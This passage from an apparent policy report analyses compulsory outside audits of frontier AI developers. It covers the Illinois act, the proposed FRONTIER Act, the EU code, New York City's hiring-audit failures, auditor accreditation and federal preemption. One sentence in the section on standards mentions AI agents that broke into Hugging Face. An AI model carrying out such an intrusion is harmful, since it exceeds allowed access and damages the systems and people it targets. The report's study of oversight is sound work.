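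The auditor's right of access has a similar weakness. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The wording does not mention interviews or running tests on the models. An auditor could read in Heron's safety file that the company monitors every agent, but would have no express right to ask an engineer whether that was true.

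The Act protects some employees who report dangers. Like California's law, it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who reported. New York's law has no protection for whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). However, the Illinois protection covers only staff responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to state or federal authorities, superiors, or colleagues with power to investigate. The list doesn't include outside evaluators or auditors, so the Act would not clearly protect an employee dismissed for what he told METR. Two former OpenAI researchers say this happened to them (see section 7).

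### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. Its annual compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois but improves on it by giving auditors access to personnel and systems as well as documents. It would also apply to any frontier developer with revenues above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. A developer that spends that much but has only $100 million a year in revenue would therefore be covered, whereas it would escape the Illinois audit.

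The larger change would require the biggest companies to each hire an "independent verification organization", a firm or non-profit licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would cover only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Cybersecurity Dive describes an earlier draft under which all large frontier developers would have had to hire one of these organisations, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have certified them.

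The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, a much harder question than whether the company had followed its own rules. It would report at least every six months, and its assessments would cover models used only inside the company. It would send each report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

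If a verifier reported on 1 March that Heron's maker needed a better filter, the company would have until 15 March to describe what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would then have a week to give its opinion on whether this was enough. By 31 March the company would have to send the government the main findings and the verifier's opinion.

This duty to answer is much stronger than anything in the voluntary commitments, but a company could meet the deadline by replying that it would do nothing. The Commerce Department could later make some corrections mandatory through rules the bill requires it to write. The government could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it.

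Breaking the rules on audits and verification would cost up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. A year without an audit could therefore cost $365 million, a serious sum even for a frontier developer.

The bill would also provide an independent check on redactions, which OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lacks (see section 7). Federal officials, or state attorneys general who had opted in, could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction in a verifier's report. The department could read the full text and would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified.

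#### A standard with room for argument

The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Heron 3 would bring benefits worth $50 billion, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would expect a loss of $10 billion and approve the company's precautions, while one who put it at 10 per cent would expect a loss of $100 billion and reject them. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to say which of them is wrong.

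This matters because the company would choose and pay its verifier. Heron's maker could look for one whose methods tend to produce low estimates, as in the example of the five testing firms in section 4. The licence is meant to prevent the worst cases by requiring applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to submit their methods for approval. The company could still choose among the approved verifiers.

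| Law | On whom, and from when | To be tested | To disclose | To act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Yes; by outsiders under the code, with two exceptions | Mainly to the AI Office | Yes; the Commission can order changes or a recall |
| California and New York | Large frontier developers; January 2026 and January 2027 | No audit | Frameworks and reports on new models | Mainly to follow their own frameworks |
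| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million; audits from January 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | Redacted audit report | To follow their own frameworks |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Large developers, one year after enactment; the largest, one year after a licensed verifier has capacity | Annual audit; for the largest, continuing verification too | Redacted reports to the public, full ones to the government | To answer recommendations; emergency orders for imminent catastrophe |

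None of the American measures in the table requires a company to submit each model to an outside test before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a requirement in 2025. Their plan, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require the most powerful models to go through a testing programme in the Department of Energy before reaching the market.

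### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has already tried compulsory AI audits, and they failed. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit result.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for published audit reports and notices to candidates at 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

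An employer with no published audit may still be obeying the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and leaves the employer to decide whether its tool does. The employer might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so these figures do not mean that 95 per cent broke the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

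The city did little to check whether companies complied. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's consumer protection department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied heavily on complaints, although rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part in the decision.

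Even if every employer had complied, the law would not have required them to act on a bad result. A company whose tool favoured men could publish that finding and keep using the tool, although it might then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. That risk gives employers another reason to decide that the testing law does not apply to them.

The Illinois audit should avoid some of these problems. Revenue is easy to check, few companies are covered, and from January 2027 large frontier developers must register with the state, which will publish a list of them. Anyone can then compare that list with the published audits. Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify, but a developer of leading models could not plausibly deny passing the threshold. The European exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" is closer to the New York problem, because it also depends on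 the company's own classification.

### What a statute cannot supply by itself

*Outsider Oversight*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, compares audits in finance, health, the environment and other fields. It concludes that audits are unlikely to hold AI companies to account unless lawmakers also design the institutions around those audits. An order to hire an auditor works only if good auditors exist, they know what to measure, and somebody will notice if they do the job badly.

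#### Standards

Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but auditors of frontier AI have little to refer to, so two of them could meet the requirement with very different amounts of work. AEF-1 sets conditions for evaluators' work (see section 5), but it contains no test that a model or a safety framework can pass or fail.

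Schuett and colleagues warn lawmakers against writing detailed rules too early. They argue that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mainly with broad principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how companies apply them, and making the rules more specific as knowledge improves. For example, a rule written in 2023 requiring every model to refuse a fixed list of dangerous questions would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

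Their advice depends on a regulator with enough expertise to judge whether a company's approach is adequate, so they also call for building that expertise urgently. With a weak regulator, broad principles would constrain companies little more than the voluntary commitments did.

Audits can go out of date as well. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An annual audit of Heron finished in January would be a poor guide in June if the company had since given the model access to customers' bank accounts. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by requiring a verifier to report within seven days if it decides an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

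#### Accreditation and oversight of auditors

Arthur Andersen was licensed and worked under detailed standards when it audited Enron. After the Enron scandal and others, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, a non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They also suggest grades of accreditation and endorsements for specialities, so that a team qualified to test for hacking could not present itself as qualified in biology.

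Illinois has no such body. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier safety, but the company hiring the auditor is the first to judge whether it meets that requirement.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department this role. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Verifiers would therefore be safer reporting a weakness they were unsure about than staying silent.

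The threat works only if someone is likely to discover a lax report. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for many years. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, but the bill sets no rate for them. If the department re-checked a random fifth of reports, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, a verifier reporting every six months would have a 74 per cent chance of being re-checked at least once within three years. At one report in fifty, the chance would be about 11 per cent.

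#### Protection from retaliation and from lawsuits

An auditor who criticises Heron's maker in Illinois may lose the contract the next year, because the Act does not limit when the company can replace her. The three-year contracts discussed in section 5 would help, and a rule requiring companies to explain publicly why they changed auditors would too.

Evaluators also need some protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for good-faith auditing, but only for auditors who follow established good practice, and only if victims still have someone to sue. The FRONTIER Act arguably protects auditors too much. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, even if its work was careless, unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Victims could still sue the developer, and few firms would accept the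 job if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity makes re-checks even more important, since fear of a lawsuit would no longer encourage verifiers to be careful.

#### Enough trained people

If six companies each needed a permanent verification team of fifteen, they would need 90 of the few hundred specialists who evaluate frontier AI safety full-time at non-profits and state institutes (see section 5). Many of the rest would be unsuitable because they had recently worked for one of the six companies, or because their employers had other contracts with those companies.

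The laws handle this shortage differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline for the largest companies would start running only when a licensed verifier could take on a client, and the European code excuses a company that cannot find an evaluator. Both rules avoid demanding the impossible, but they also weaken the duty if nobody trains more evaluators. Illinois allows no such excuse. Its deadline gives the market about a year and a half to grow, and if the market doesn't, audits in 2028 could be hurried or superficial. The FRONTIER Act would at least expose the problem through a yearly official report on how many verifiers exist, how much work they can take and how independent they are.

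### Whether to impose duties now

People who want binding duties soon can point out that six companies that agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework had not done so when researchers checked, and nobody could penalise them. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more documents would not be enough, because many important details are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said even the FRONTIER Act's June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

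Of the sceptics' objections, box-ticking is the most serious for Illinois, whose auditors will mainly check whether companies follow rules the companies wrote themselves. A firm could earn a clean report every year by promising little and keeping its promise. That is a reason to give auditors a harder question to answer, as the FRONTIER Act would, and to let them comment on the framework itself. It is a weaker reason to have no audit, because even a compliance audit would catch a company that tested one version of a model and released another.

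There is good reason to worry about captured auditors wherever companies pick and pay them, as they still do under both American schemes. Gujarat shows that this arrangement can be changed cheaply. Congress or the Illinois legislature could let a public body assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy, without changing the rest of the law.

Cost is a reasonable objection for small companies but not for those covered here. Congressman Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it targets only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, is more concerned that companies will have to satisfy different rules in every state. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he calls for a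 single national approach and warns that some services may otherwise leave states where compliance is too difficult. Three similar frontier laws are not yet much of a burden, but fifty different audits would be.

Governments can also create an obligation without passing a safety law. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, especially in defence and health. This condition could take effect sooner than a new law, and it would give auditors practice before audits were required more widely. But a company with no interest in government work could ignore it.

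#### The administration and the states

The Trump administration prefers companies to police themselves, as they agreed to do in the White House Accord, and it has tried to hold back state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these efforts. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore invalid.

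None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state's law. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Butler's group said the new version removed important testing requirements.

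Congress can override the states, and whether it should has become the main dispute over the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a provision that would block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI," according to Keith.

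The effect on audits could be smaller than it sounds, because companies would exchange the Illinois audit for a similar federal one. The greater loss would be that states could not try anything stronger, such as compulsory testing before release. In November Trahan published a revised plan that would let state laws remain in force if they are more protective than the federal one. States could then still experiment, but somebody would have to decide whether, for example, a state audit with better access but smaller fines is more protective than the federal version.

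The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to committee on 23 July and that it was still there in September. By the end of November its sponsors were rewriting it. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the party's AI legislation will take. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models, but calls the timing uncertain because the president can still block a bill. Unless Congress acts sooner, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States will be in Illinois in 2028.
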